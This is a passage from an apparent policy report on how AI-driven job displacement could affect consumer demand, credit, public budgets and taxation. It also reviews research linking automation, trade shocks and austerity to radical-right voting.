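Chen's proof of where the explosive regime begins seems to contain a mistake. In a model of this kind, a negative eigenvalue means that a small disturbance dies away rather than grows. The eigenvalue in the proof is negative when displacement is highly sensitive, but Chen says that displacement explodes in that case. The mistake may only be a wrong sign, but as the proof stands, the threshold between the regimes has no valid proof, and the results rest on the simulations.

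In those simulations, rapid AI progress with no policy response cuts consumer spending by 5 to 12 percent over ten years. In the 2007–09 recession, spending fell by 5 percent within two years. Chen defines "rapid" as AI capability growing by 20 percent a year, but capability has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say whether real progress is faster or slower than that.

He also ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. The median run was benign, but about 14 percent of runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges he chose to sample, so it is not the probability of a crisis. At least one of his other choices biases the model towards larger shortfalls. He assumes that workers spend 85 cents of an extra dollar and owners only 15, although he cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for owners. Moving a dollar from wages to profits therefore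 cuts spending by 70 cents in his model, but would cut it by 50 cents if owners spent 35.

For debts, Chen considers a borrower whose income is one and a half times her loan payments. If *r* is that ratio and *σ* is the volatility of her income, her yearly chance of default is

*P* = Φ(−ln *r* / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *r* = 1.5 and *σ* = 0.2, the chance is about 2 percent. A permanent income loss of 20 percent lowers *r* to 1.2 and raises the chance to 18 percent, and a loss of 30 percent raises it to 40 percent. Each further cut does more harm than the last.

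The curve is plausible, but the borrower is not typical. Chen calls her a representative prime borrower, yet her loan payments take two-thirds of her income. For someone whose payments take one-third, the same formula gives a chance of default close to zero after a 20 percent loss of income. The chance would reach 2 percent only if that borrower lost half her income. The formula also leaves out savings and the option of selling the house. Default is a real danger for households that were already stretched, and for people whose pay falls as far as that of CitriniResearch's product manager, but an average pay cut across a profession probably wouldn't cause mass default.

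Chen argues that borrowers' income losses would lead to a crisis only if they were lasting, they hit many similar borrowers together, and lenders were unable or unwilling to ease loan terms. AI could bring about the first two conditions. Loan terms depend on interest rates, house prices and banks, which often prefer a smaller payment to a foreclosure. Chen points out that house prices fell by 40 percent in Detroit when its car industry declined in the 2000s, and by 30 percent in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. Both cities suffered badly, but neither downturn necessarily set off a national crisis. Income losses concentrated in San Francisco and Seattle might also do severe local damage without setting off a national crisis.

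Private credit looks more fragile, though for reasons that mostly predate AI. Chen estimates that US life insurers held $600–800 billion in private credit and other alternative assets by 2024. Funds value their loans with models and publish the results 60 to 90 days later, so losses can build up before anyone outside sees them. AI adds a reason many of these loans could go bad together. The losses in the Citrini scenario are still fairly modest. Its fund managers put their software exposure at 7 to 13 percent of assets. If lenders marked all of it down to 58 cents on the dollar, a fund at the top of that range would lose about 5.5 percent of its assets. A fund with locked-in investors can absorb that loss. An insurer with fixed promises to policyholders and little capital might not, if such loans made up much of its portfolio.

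### Replies to the scenario

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight within a week of the essay. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Flight first pointed to job postings for software engineers, which had risen 11 percent in a year. The rise is fair evidence against a labour market collapse in early 2026, and employment data since then have not shown one either, but it doesn't show what more capable systems will do in 2028.

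His main argument is that AI lowers the cost of producing things, competition makes companies pass the savings on to customers, and wages then buy more. This has happened with most earlier technologies, and it is the strongest reason to doubt the spiral. The argument works less well for people in debt, because a mortgage payment doesn't shrink when prices fall. Suppose a household earns $100,000, pays $30,000 on its mortgage and spends the rest. If its income drops by 20 percent, it has $50,000 left to spend instead of $70,000. If prices also fall by 10 percent, that $50,000 buys what about $55,600 did before, which is still a fifth less than the household used to spend. Prices would have to fall by nearly 29 percent to make up the loss. Households that keep their jobs would be much better off, and their extra spending might make up for the cuts by those that lost income.

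Chen accepts that falling prices could weaken or prevent the crisis he models. He expects the effect to be small if firms keep the savings as profit, or if people spend most of their money on things that AI hardly makes cheaper, such as housing and health care.

Flight also argued that the Citrini scenario requires labour income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. Lichtenberg reports his argument that profits get reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent. Flight's objection identifies the weak point in "Ghost GDP", but it overstates what the scenario requires. Demand can fall if owners spend less than the workers did, as long as nobody borrows and invests the difference. Whether somebody does depends partly on interest rates, so the central bank's response matters. A rate cut can support total spending, even though it can't make a product manager competitive with CitriniResearch's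 $200-a-month AI agent. It can also reduce mortgage payments for people who still qualify to refinance, but those who have just lost their salaries are unlikely to qualify.

Another of Flight's brakes is physical. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms now use. If that pushed the cost of computing above the cost of a worker for some task, the worker would keep the task. In the Falk–Tsoukalas model, this means that *c* rises and *s* shrinks. Computing costs can certainly slow automation. They are a poor guarantee over several years, because new data centres and more efficient models push costs the other way. (Flight also expects firms to adopt AI slowly at first, as they did earlier technologies.)

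AI could also lead to an outcome between the spiral and a smooth recovery, in which output per head grows while wages stagnate. This happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, a period that the economic historian Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Allen told the *Financial Times* that he thinks the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. If he is right, that is evidence against the spiral, since US workers' share of income has drifted down for decades without demand collapsing. But the Citrini scenario would require a much faster shift in income, which would leave credit, investment and policy less time to make up for lost spending.

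### If AI earns too little

CitriniResearch assumes that AI is so capable that companies can't stop buying it. But a crisis could also begin if AI disappoints investors, who have bet so much on it that this alone could do serious damage.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), set out this risk in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (October 2026). She wrote that investment in AI will probably exceed the sums that went into railways, electricity grids and the internet, and that more and more of it is borrowed. The companies that run the largest data centres now account for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier.

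Much of the money also returns to its source, because data-centre companies invest in AI laboratories that buy computing capacity from them. While business is good, each deal makes both sides look stronger. If a laboratory's sales disappoint, the data-centre company loses a customer and some of the value of its investment, but still has to pay its bondholders. Georgieva also lists shocks to confidence, such as a serious incident with a leading AI model or a cyberattack that cuts people off from their deposits. In her severe scenario, a fall in share prices spreads through these linked and indebted firms.

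The AI boom is also currently supporting demand, mainly in the United States and in the Asian countries that make the hardware. The boom's capital spending is part of the answer to CitriniResearch, but it would disappear in a bust. Construction workers and chip suppliers would lose income first, and shareholders would feel poorer and spend less.

AI could disappoint investors and still displace many workers. If AI turned out not to work, it would probably displace few people, but AI companies can also lose money on a product that works very well. If competition drives the price of AI down to its running costs, customers benefit and whoever financed the data centres takes the loss. The data centres would still exist after a bankruptcy and could be used to sell computing more cheaply, while managers facing a recession would be looking for costs to cut. In that case, credit losses would come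 first and displacement would follow, when banks and insurers had little capital to spare.

A bust on its own is the more familiar problem. Central banks know how to lend during a panic, and Georgieva thinks existing tools, such as capital requirements and limits on concentrated exposures, can contain much of the risk beforehand. She also expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade, so she is warning about the transition, not forecasting a collapse.

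### How losses could cross borders

A country can lose income to AI without automating any of its own jobs. India earns more than $200 billion a year from exporting computer services, according to CitriniResearch, and uses the money to pay for imports. In CitriniResearch's scenario, foreign clients cancel their contracts because AI agents are cheaper than Indian programmers. The rupee loses 18 percent against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 the government is in preliminary talks with the IMF. CitriniResearch gives no model for the 18 percent, and a cheaper rupee would help India's other exporters. Still, the link between lost export income and a weaker currency is direct. A country in that position can't freely cut interest rates to support demand, because lower rates would tend to weaken its currency further.

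Paying for AI can also reduce local spending. In Banerjee and Wang's region, usage fees go to a supplier elsewhere, so spending falls even if residents own all the local firms. The same would hold for a country that buys most of its AI from American companies. Its firms may become more productive, and their customers may pay less, but part of the money that used to go to local wages goes to foreign companies.

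An investment bust would instead pass losses on through asset holdings. Investors in many countries own shares and bonds in AI companies, and Georgieva warns that "the losses could spread around the world". Some countries differ in whether AI's success or failure would hurt them more. Taiwan and South Korea do well in the Citrini scenario, because demand for chips holds up while office workers lose their jobs, but a bust would hit them early. India would lose most if AI succeeded.

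If AI displaces workers in countries that import it, those workers would need help from their governments. But much of the income that replaced their wages would go to companies based abroad, where it is harder to tax.

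## How displacement could strain public budgets

AI could reduce government revenue even while it makes a country richer, because governments tend to tax wages more heavily than profits. In 2026, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that job losses could cut US federal revenue sharply. But three economists at Harvard and Brookings calculated that same year that AI could leave the federal government with much less debt than it would otherwise have. Both findings could be right, because the two groups studied different shocks over different periods.

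### Which taxes fall on wages

The US government gets most of its money from the payroll tax and the individual income tax. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), RAND's main study of the question, treated both as taxes on labour and put their combined share at 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024.

That overstates the exposure, because people also pay income tax on dividends and business profits. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income, which leaves roughly three-quarters of federal revenue coming from taxes on wages. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026) puts the share at about two-thirds. Pensions may explain part of the difference, since Korinek and Lockwood count retirement income with wages. Retirees would still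 pay tax on their pensions if employers stopped hiring.

The loss of a well-paid job costs the government most, because income tax rates rise with pay. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress. In 2022, federal taxes took 20.6 percent of income across all households and 25.9 percent in the top fifth. If someone's salary drops from $180,000 to $45,000, as it does for the product manager in the Citrini scenario, she loses three-quarters of her pay and the government loses more than three-quarters of her tax. (Social Security taxes apply only up to a maximum salary, which weakens this effect at the very top.)

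European governments rely less on taxing wages than the US federal government does, and more on taxing spending. In Britain, income tax and national insurance make up 42 percent of tax revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. But total British taxes are roughly 35 percent of GDP, compared with about 17 percent for US federal taxes. If a tenth of wage taxes disappeared, Britain would therefore lose revenue worth about 1.5 percent of GDP, and the US federal government about 1.1 percent. Job losses could also reduce sales tax revenue, because workers pay most of their sales taxes out of wages.

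### How much tax the profits would pay

When AI replaces a worker, her former salary becomes profit or lower prices for customers. The government can tax the profit, so its loss depends on the difference between the tax rates on wages and profit.

The US government collects far less tax on corporate profits than the top rates imply, though on paper those rates tax profits about as heavily as wages. The top rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). If a company pays 21 cents in tax on a dollar of profit and a rich shareholder pays 23.8 percent of the remaining 79 cents, the government gets almost 40 cents. But much of the stock market belongs to retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which enjoy tax advantages. Other owners can put off the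 tax until they sell, and their heirs may never pay it.

Dynan and colleagues estimated the actual tax rate on AI profits by averaging the rates on two kinds of profit. For new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing costs, CBO's figures imply a rate of about 10 percent. For existing assets and unusually high returns, they combined the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective capital gains tax of 9 percent, which gives 28 percent. They assumed that AI profits would be split evenly between the two kinds, for an average of 19 percent, and then lowered this to 15 percent to allow for evasion.

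They acknowledge that these are rough guesses, and the rate depends heavily on the half-and-half split. If most AI profits were unusually high returns, like a monopolist's, the rate before evasion would be close to 28 percent, slightly more than the 25.9 percent that the top fifth of households pay on average.

### RAND's four scenarios

Price and Suresh reduce the problem to two questions: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what the AI costs to run. The answers combine into four scenarios.

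An invented example shows why both questions matter. Suppose a worker earns $200,000 and the government collects $60,000 of it in tax. AI learns to do her job at almost no cost. If she finds a new job at half the pay, the government collects $26,000 from her. A monopolist could charge nearly $200,000 for the AI, and the company and its shareholders would pay about $30,000 in tax at a 15 percent rate.

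| Federal tax collected, compared with $60,000 before | AI sold at a monopoly price | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a job at half the pay | $56,000 | $26,000 |
| Worker finds no job | $30,000 | $0 |

Price and Suresh conclude that, at today's tax rates, extra revenue from higher profits would not make up for lost taxes on wages, and that the US would have to roughly double its corporate tax rates to match those on labour. In the example, the rate would also have to double, from 15 percent to 30. But at a rate of 28 percent, the monopolist and its shareholders would pay $56,000, which would replace most of the lost revenue. Price and Suresh recommend stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries to avoid tax, which would bring the rate companies actually pay closer to the one in the tax code.

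The zero in the last cell is too pessimistic for the economy as a whole. If AI is sold at cost, customers no longer have to pay $200,000 for the work and can spend that money on something else, and whoever earns it pays tax on it. Revenue falls as far as the table shows only if total spending in dollars falls too. Price and Suresh consider this possible, because cheap AI could undercut many firms and push prices down across the economy. Tax receipts would then shrink even if people could buy as much as before, while the government's debts would stay the same in dollars. This is a reason for a central bank to keep total spending from falling, which was also a conclusion of the section on lost wages.

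RAND's researchers examined both a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labour and a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. They compare the fiscal shock of the transition to a recession, even if the displaced workers find jobs with similar pay. The US budget has survived many recessions, but the danger is greater if workers find no new jobs, because the lost revenue doesn't come back.

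As a rough estimate, if wage taxes bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, they equal about 11.3 percent of GDP. Losing a tenth of them would reduce revenue by 1.1 percent of GDP. If the displaced workers had paid 1.4 times as much tax as the average worker, the loss would be 1.6 percent. If the government recovered half of that by taxing profits, the net loss would be 0.8 percent of GDP.

The speed of displacement matters at least as much as the total. Price, Martineau and Wenger report an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals among those hit hardest. At a steady pace, displacement would reach 3 to 5 percent by the early 2030s, so the 10 percent case would require it to happen two or three times as fast.

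### Why faster growth could reduce debt

Dynan and colleagues projected federal debt over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. In CBO's latest forecast, debt held by the public rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. That forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year over the first decade to the growth of total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Dynan and colleagues modelled four larger boosts from AI.

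| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's forecast | – | – | – | 175 |
| First | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Second | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of households | 126 |
| Third | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth of households | 126 |
| Fourth | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 |

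In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower than in CBO's forecast, but only 2 of those points come from extra revenue. About 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. After people retire, for example, their Social Security pensions rise only in line with prices, so the pensions fall behind if everyone else gets richer. Another 7 points are the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

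So the improvement depends on Congress letting retirees, schools and the armed forces fall behind the rest of the country for three decades. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, because Congress has for decades kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable as a share of GDP. They warn that the improvement could therefore be partly illusory.

Greater inequality helps the federal budget in the second scenario because rich households pay higher tax rates. The third scenario adds job losses, with unemployment one percentage point higher and the share of adults in the labour force one point lower. About 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs the US lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Debt is the same as in the second scenario only because Dynan and colleagues assume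 the remaining workers make up for the lost labour. They also leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim.

The fourth scenario is closest to the one this report examines. Productivity growth is a percentage point higher than in CBO's forecast. Over 30 years, unemployment rises by two percentage points and the share of adults in the labour force falls by four. Companies replace the missing workers with more capital, so GDP is higher than it would otherwise have been, by 9 percent after ten years, 21 percent after twenty and 35 percent after thirty. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of households. People who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned without AI, and people who lose them are presumably worse off.

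The boost to productivity growth is twice as large as in the second scenario, but debt ends up the same 49 points lower because the government taxes the extra income at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent. If it could tax that income at the higher rate, debt would end up 94 points lower, at 81 percent of GDP, which is less than today. The lower rate therefore adds debt equal to 45 percent of GDP over three decades.

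This is good evidence that a slow shift from labour to capital would not bankrupt the US government, but much weaker evidence about a fast shift. In the fourth scenario, AI removes 6 percent of workers over 30 years, or about 0.2 percent a year, and output never falls. Dynan and colleagues mention that demand could stay too weak because rich people save more, but they don't model this. They also say that faster job losses would be more disruptive and put more pressure on Congress to respond.

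### Revenue in the next few years

In the Budget Lab at Yale's scenario of rapid AI growth, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and labour's share of income falls, but federal revenue in 2030 is still $216 billion higher than CBO expects. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, which reproduces the main findings, puts this increase at 3.3 percent and says it would be roughly twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the extra revenue.

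Supporting people who lose their jobs would also add to federal debt. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes another analysis by the lab, in which debt is about 100 percent of GDP in 2035 if productivity surges and everyone keeps working. If many people instead leave the labour force and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, roughly the current cost of unemployment benefits, debt is about 108 percent.

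Paying $5,500 each to 17 million people, a tenth of the US labour force, would cost about $94 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. That is small compared with the lost taxes, but the payment would also be very small for someone who used to earn $100,000. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. How much displacement costs the government depends heavily on how much support it chooses to provide within this range.

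The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, thinks the tax base is safe. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* starts with a labour share of 57 percent of GDP and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion. With ordinary growth, revenue would be $4.9 trillion a year later. Revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion only if the labour share dropped to about 52 percent in that year, and would stay below that level for ten years only if the share sank to 21 percent. The labour share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

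ITIF's arithmetic is sound, but a government can get into trouble long before its revenue falls in dollars, because pensions, salaries and medical bills rise every year. If the labour share fell by four points in a year, ITIF's model would show revenue staying about level, leaving the government with about $200 billion less than it had expected. ITIF also assumes that the economy keeps growing at its usual pace, which rules out a recession. But it counts no extra tax on the capital income that replaces wages, so it overstates the loss.

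ITIF's historical argument may not apply to more capable AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. By then almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job, and labour's share of income has dropped from 60 percent to 45 percent. Workers as a whole still earn about as much as they would have without AI because, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, GDP is about 32 percent higher, and 45 percent of the larger GDP is about the same amount as 60 percent of the smaller one. In that case ITIF's premise would be wrong, but its conclusion might still hold because total wages wouldn't fall.

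The strain would then come from spending. Restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP a year. Tabarrok thinks this exaggerates the problem, since a young person can become a nurse instead of an accountant and need no compensation. He accepts that such career choices would help little by 2030. He also points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a slump. That shows the government can pay out large sums quickly, but 9 percent would be more than three times as much, and the need might last.

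These economists therefore disagree mainly about what will happen to output. If GDP grows quickly while AI displaces workers, federal revenue probably rises, though by less than in past booms. If displaced workers cut their spending enough to reduce output, as in the Citrini scenario, revenue falls and the 30-year projections offer little reassurance. The data so far don't settle this, because displacement has been too small to affect revenue much.

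### How a revenue loss becomes a debt problem

Economists use a simple rule to follow a government's debt as a percentage of GDP:

change in debt ≈ (*r* − *g*) × debt + primary deficit

Here *r* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest, minus revenue. Interest adds to the debt, while growth shrinks it relative to the economy.

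A hypothetical country has debt of 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2 percent of GDP. Its interest rate and growth rate are both 4 percent, so its debt rises by 2 percentage points of GDP a year. AI then displaces enough workers to reduce its revenue by 1.6 percent of GDP.

| Case | *r* | *g* | Primary deficit | Rise in debt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
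| Revenue falls and lenders worry | 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Revenue falls and lenders want safe bonds | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Revenue falls, lenders worry and growth halves | 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| An AI boom with no loss of revenue | 5 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

In the second case, debt reaches about 123 percent of GDP after five years, compared with 110 percent without the shock. That is uncomfortable, but revenue losses of this size could lead to a default in the near term only if something else went wrong, such as investors refusing to lend.

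Bond markets can either dampen the shock or make it worse. In an ordinary slump, investors buy the bonds of governments they trust, which lowers interest rates and offsets part of the lost revenue. But if investors doubt that a government will ever close its deficit, they demand higher rates, which enlarge the deficit and deepen their doubts. AI could push rates up even without such doubts. CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. Dynan and colleagues add that heavy investment in computing and energy could push rates up further, although foreign money could hold them down.

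Higher market rates take time to raise a government's interest costs, because they apply only to new bonds, including those that replace maturing ones. If our invented country replaces a fifth of its debt each year, a one-point rise in market rates raises its average rate by 0.2 points in the first year. The rise from 4 to 5 percent in the table would take about five years. The average rate would rise much faster in a country that borrows mostly for short periods.

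Interest rates matter more for countries that start with more debt. A one-point rise in the average rate costs 0.6 percent of GDP a year if debt is 60 percent of GDP, and 2 percent if debt is 200 percent. Germany's debt is near 60 percent of GDP, that of the United States is 101 percent, and Japan's gross debt is above 200 percent. The United States borrows in dollars, which its own central bank issues, so it need not run out of them, though paying its debts by creating money could cause inflation. Italy and France have less freedom because they share a central bank with the other euro countries, and an Indian government that had to defend the rupee would have even less.

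### Why US states would feel it first

Unlike the federal government, US states mostly can't borrow to get through a bad year. Dynan and colleagues note that rules keep state and local governments' everyday budgets close to balance and allow borrowing mainly for capital projects such as roads.

Suppose a state spends $50 billion a year and gets $20 billion of it from income tax. If displacement reduces income tax receipts by a tenth, the state loses $2 billion, or 4 percent of its budget. It can use its reserves for a year or two. After that, a balanced-budget rule forces it to raise taxes or cut spending on services such as schools and health care, while more of its residents need help. Either choice takes money out of the local economy when workers are already spending less. Such rules raise the loop gain described earlier because they turn a fall in revenue into a further fall in demand.

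These losses would be uneven. California collects a great deal of income tax from well-paid people, many of whom work in software. For now, taxes on the same people's gains on AI shares also help support its budget. A state that lost both sources of revenue at once, through displacement and a fall in share prices, would have to make large cuts quickly.

Congress can prevent much of the strain on state budgets by sending states money, as it did after the 2008 crisis and again in the pandemic. States are therefore unlikely to fail on a large scale as long as Congress can pass an aid bill. A six-month delay in that aid would hurt states much more than it would hurt the federal government.

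### What governments could tax instead

A 4 percent consumption tax would make up for lost revenue equal to 1.6 percent of GDP if the taxed consumption were worth 40 percent of GDP. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax at several times that rate, though the United States has none.

Korinek and Lockwood favour moving taxation from wages to consumption, because a consumption tax raises money from the owners of AI when they spend their profits, without discouraging them from building data centres. For the same reason, they accept taxes on AI services such as chatbot subscriptions or robot deliveries if the final customer pays them. They oppose taxing robots or computing hardware, at least for now, because that makes the investment that drives growth more expensive. If AI systems one day run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn, there will be little consumption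 to tax, and governments may need to tax what those systems accumulate.

A switch to consumption taxes would also help workers directly. Tabarrok calculates that if labour's share of GDP fell to 45 percent, each dollar moved from wage taxes to consumption taxes would lower workers' net tax bill by 55 cents, which owners of capital would pay instead. Shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would therefore save workers 2.75 percent of GDP. This assumes that workers account for 45 percent of consumption, which Tabarrok expects only in the long run. Workers spend more of their income than owners do, so the savings would be smaller in the first years, for example 40 cents per dollar if workers accounted for 60 percent of consumption. The switch would do little for people without wages, who would pay higher prices.

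Higher taxes on capital would address the gap between 49 and 94 points of debt reduction in Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario. Price and Suresh recommend higher corporate taxes for this reason. ITIF objects that these taxes would reduce investment and research and help China catch up. The objection has some merit, and capital can also move abroad, so a country that raises its rates alone collects less than expected. The objection is weakest for monopoly profits, because a company that earns far more than it needs to justify an investment will still make that investment after paying more tax. But such profits are hard to distinguish from the ordinary reward for taking a risk.

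Taxes aimed specifically at AI have more political appeal. Thomson Reuters describes two bills introduced in Congress. Representative Greg Casar's would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the money on creating jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders's would set up a national AI wealth fund and could pay the proceeds directly to Americans. But a tax on AI can't both slow it down and raise much money, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, because discouraging AI use leaves less of it to tax. The automation tax in the last section has the same limit, because it is meant to change what firms do. Defining what to tax is also a practical problem. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one sceptic who asks what counts as one robot, or as one token, the small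 unit of text in which AI companies measure use.

A government could also hold shares in AI companies through a public fund, which would earn more if AI took over more of the economy, without any new tax. But the fund would be a poor safeguard against an investment bust, because its shares would lose value just as tax revenue fell. If the government had borrowed to buy the shares, it would still owe the debt.

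The Tax Foundation argues that governments should make only reforms that would be sound however AI turns out, and not design a tax system around the most extreme forecasts. That is sensible for the tax code as a whole, and a better-designed consumption tax or fewer loopholes for capital would qualify. But this advice leaves open what to do if the extreme forecasts come true. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass some measures in advance that would start automatically, for example when unemployment stays above a set level. They also see a risk in waiting for clearer evidence, because by the time it is clear that most of the gains have gone to owners of capital, those owners may have enough political influence to block a tax on them.

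## How job loss and austerity change politics

Governments with strained budgets cut benefits and services, often in places that have just lost jobs. Job loss and austerity each push some voters towards radical parties. Researchers can partly separate the two effects, which is useful because governments have more control over whose benefits they cut than over whether firms automate.

### Robots and the radical right

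Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on their region, education, age and sex. They then measured each person's exposure by how easily a machine could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots. This method includes people who never got such a job because a robot already did it, whom a comparison between workers in automated jobs and everyone else would miss. For example, a young man in a car-making region who has no degree counts as exposed even if he now drives a delivery van.

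People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. That is a big difference given that these parties averaged only about 5 percent support in the data, which cover western Europe from the late 1990s to 2016. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy.

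An earlier version, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also used district election results from 14 countries. To rule out local troubles as the cause of both robot purchases and votes, it predicted each country's purchases from those of other countries, and still found the shift to the radical right.

In the United States the effect looks smaller. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the growth of robots in 722 local labour markets between 2011 and 2015 with the change in the Republican presidential vote from Mitt Romney in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. Without controls, the Republican share rose 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The difference fell to about 0.4 points when they controlled for demographics, industry and trade and compared only counties in the same state. It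 was about 0.9 points when they predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980 to exclude recent local shocks. A further check based on European robot purchases is too imprecise to be useful with all the controls included.

Both sets of estimates concern industrial robots. Frey and colleagues note that their data leave out software, the kind of automation most relevant to AI.

Anelli and colleagues found that automation in Europe brought no gain for left-wing parties, and perhaps a loss for the mainstream left, even though workers at risk of automation tell pollsters that they want more redistribution. The researchers suggest that promises of compensation had lost credibility because governments were short of money after the financial crisis and the main parties' economic policies had become so similar. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had also shrunk. Stanig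 told PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that he suspects union decline is part of the explanation, though the team was still collecting the data to test this.

If AI reduces tax revenue, a party that promises to compensate displaced workers will have a harder time convincing them that it can pay.

### Chinese imports and the loss of moderates

The most detailed American evidence comes from trade. *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) examines the surge of Chinese imports after 2000, which closed factories in some places and hardly touched others. Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured each area's exposure by its mix of industries, and isolated the part of the import growth that came from China's rising productivity rather than American demand. The table compares a district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

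| Outcome, 2002–2010 | Difference in the more exposed district |
|---|---|
| Campaign money from left-wing donors | 35 percent more growth |
| Campaign money from moderate donors | 12 percent more growth, not distinguishable from zero |
| Campaign money from right-wing donors | 23 percent more growth |
| Chance of electing a liberal Democrat | 4 points lower |
| Chance of electing a moderate Democrat | 8 points lower |
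| Chance of electing a moderate Republican | 3 points lower |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 15 points higher |

Each of the three declines in the table is imprecisely estimated, but the overall pattern persisted through 2016. Yet the Republican share of the congressional vote barely moved, and in some years fell. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained votes in safe ones. An economic shock can therefore substantially change who sits in a legislature without changing many people's votes.

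The response also differed by counties' racial makeup. Conservative Republicans gained in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats gained in the others, in both cases mainly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues offer competition for public money as one explanation. Factory closures reduced local tax revenue and increased claims for benefits, so voters had more reason to back candidates who seemed likely to defend their own group's share. Job losses from AI could also reduce tax revenue and increase benefit claims.

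Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". They acknowledge that in a study by Che and colleagues, trade with China seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. The two studies cover different periods and use different methods, which may explain why their findings disagree.

They estimate that greater exposure to Chinese imports added about 0.9 points to the Republican vote in presidential elections by 2008 and 1 point by 2016. They calculate that if these imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. Frey and colleagues calculate that she would also have won those three states if robots had not spread. Both calculations can be right because Trump won each state by less than a point, so almost any factor that moved half a point of the vote was decisive.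 The calculations show how close the election was, but they don't mean that the effect of imports or robots was large.

### What benefit cuts add

The British government began cutting welfare spending in 2010. Over five years, spending per person in the average district fell by 23 percent in real terms, but the cuts ranged from 6 percent to 46 percent, and the poorest areas lost most. Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, used this variation to estimate that the cuts added between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points to the vote share of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union.

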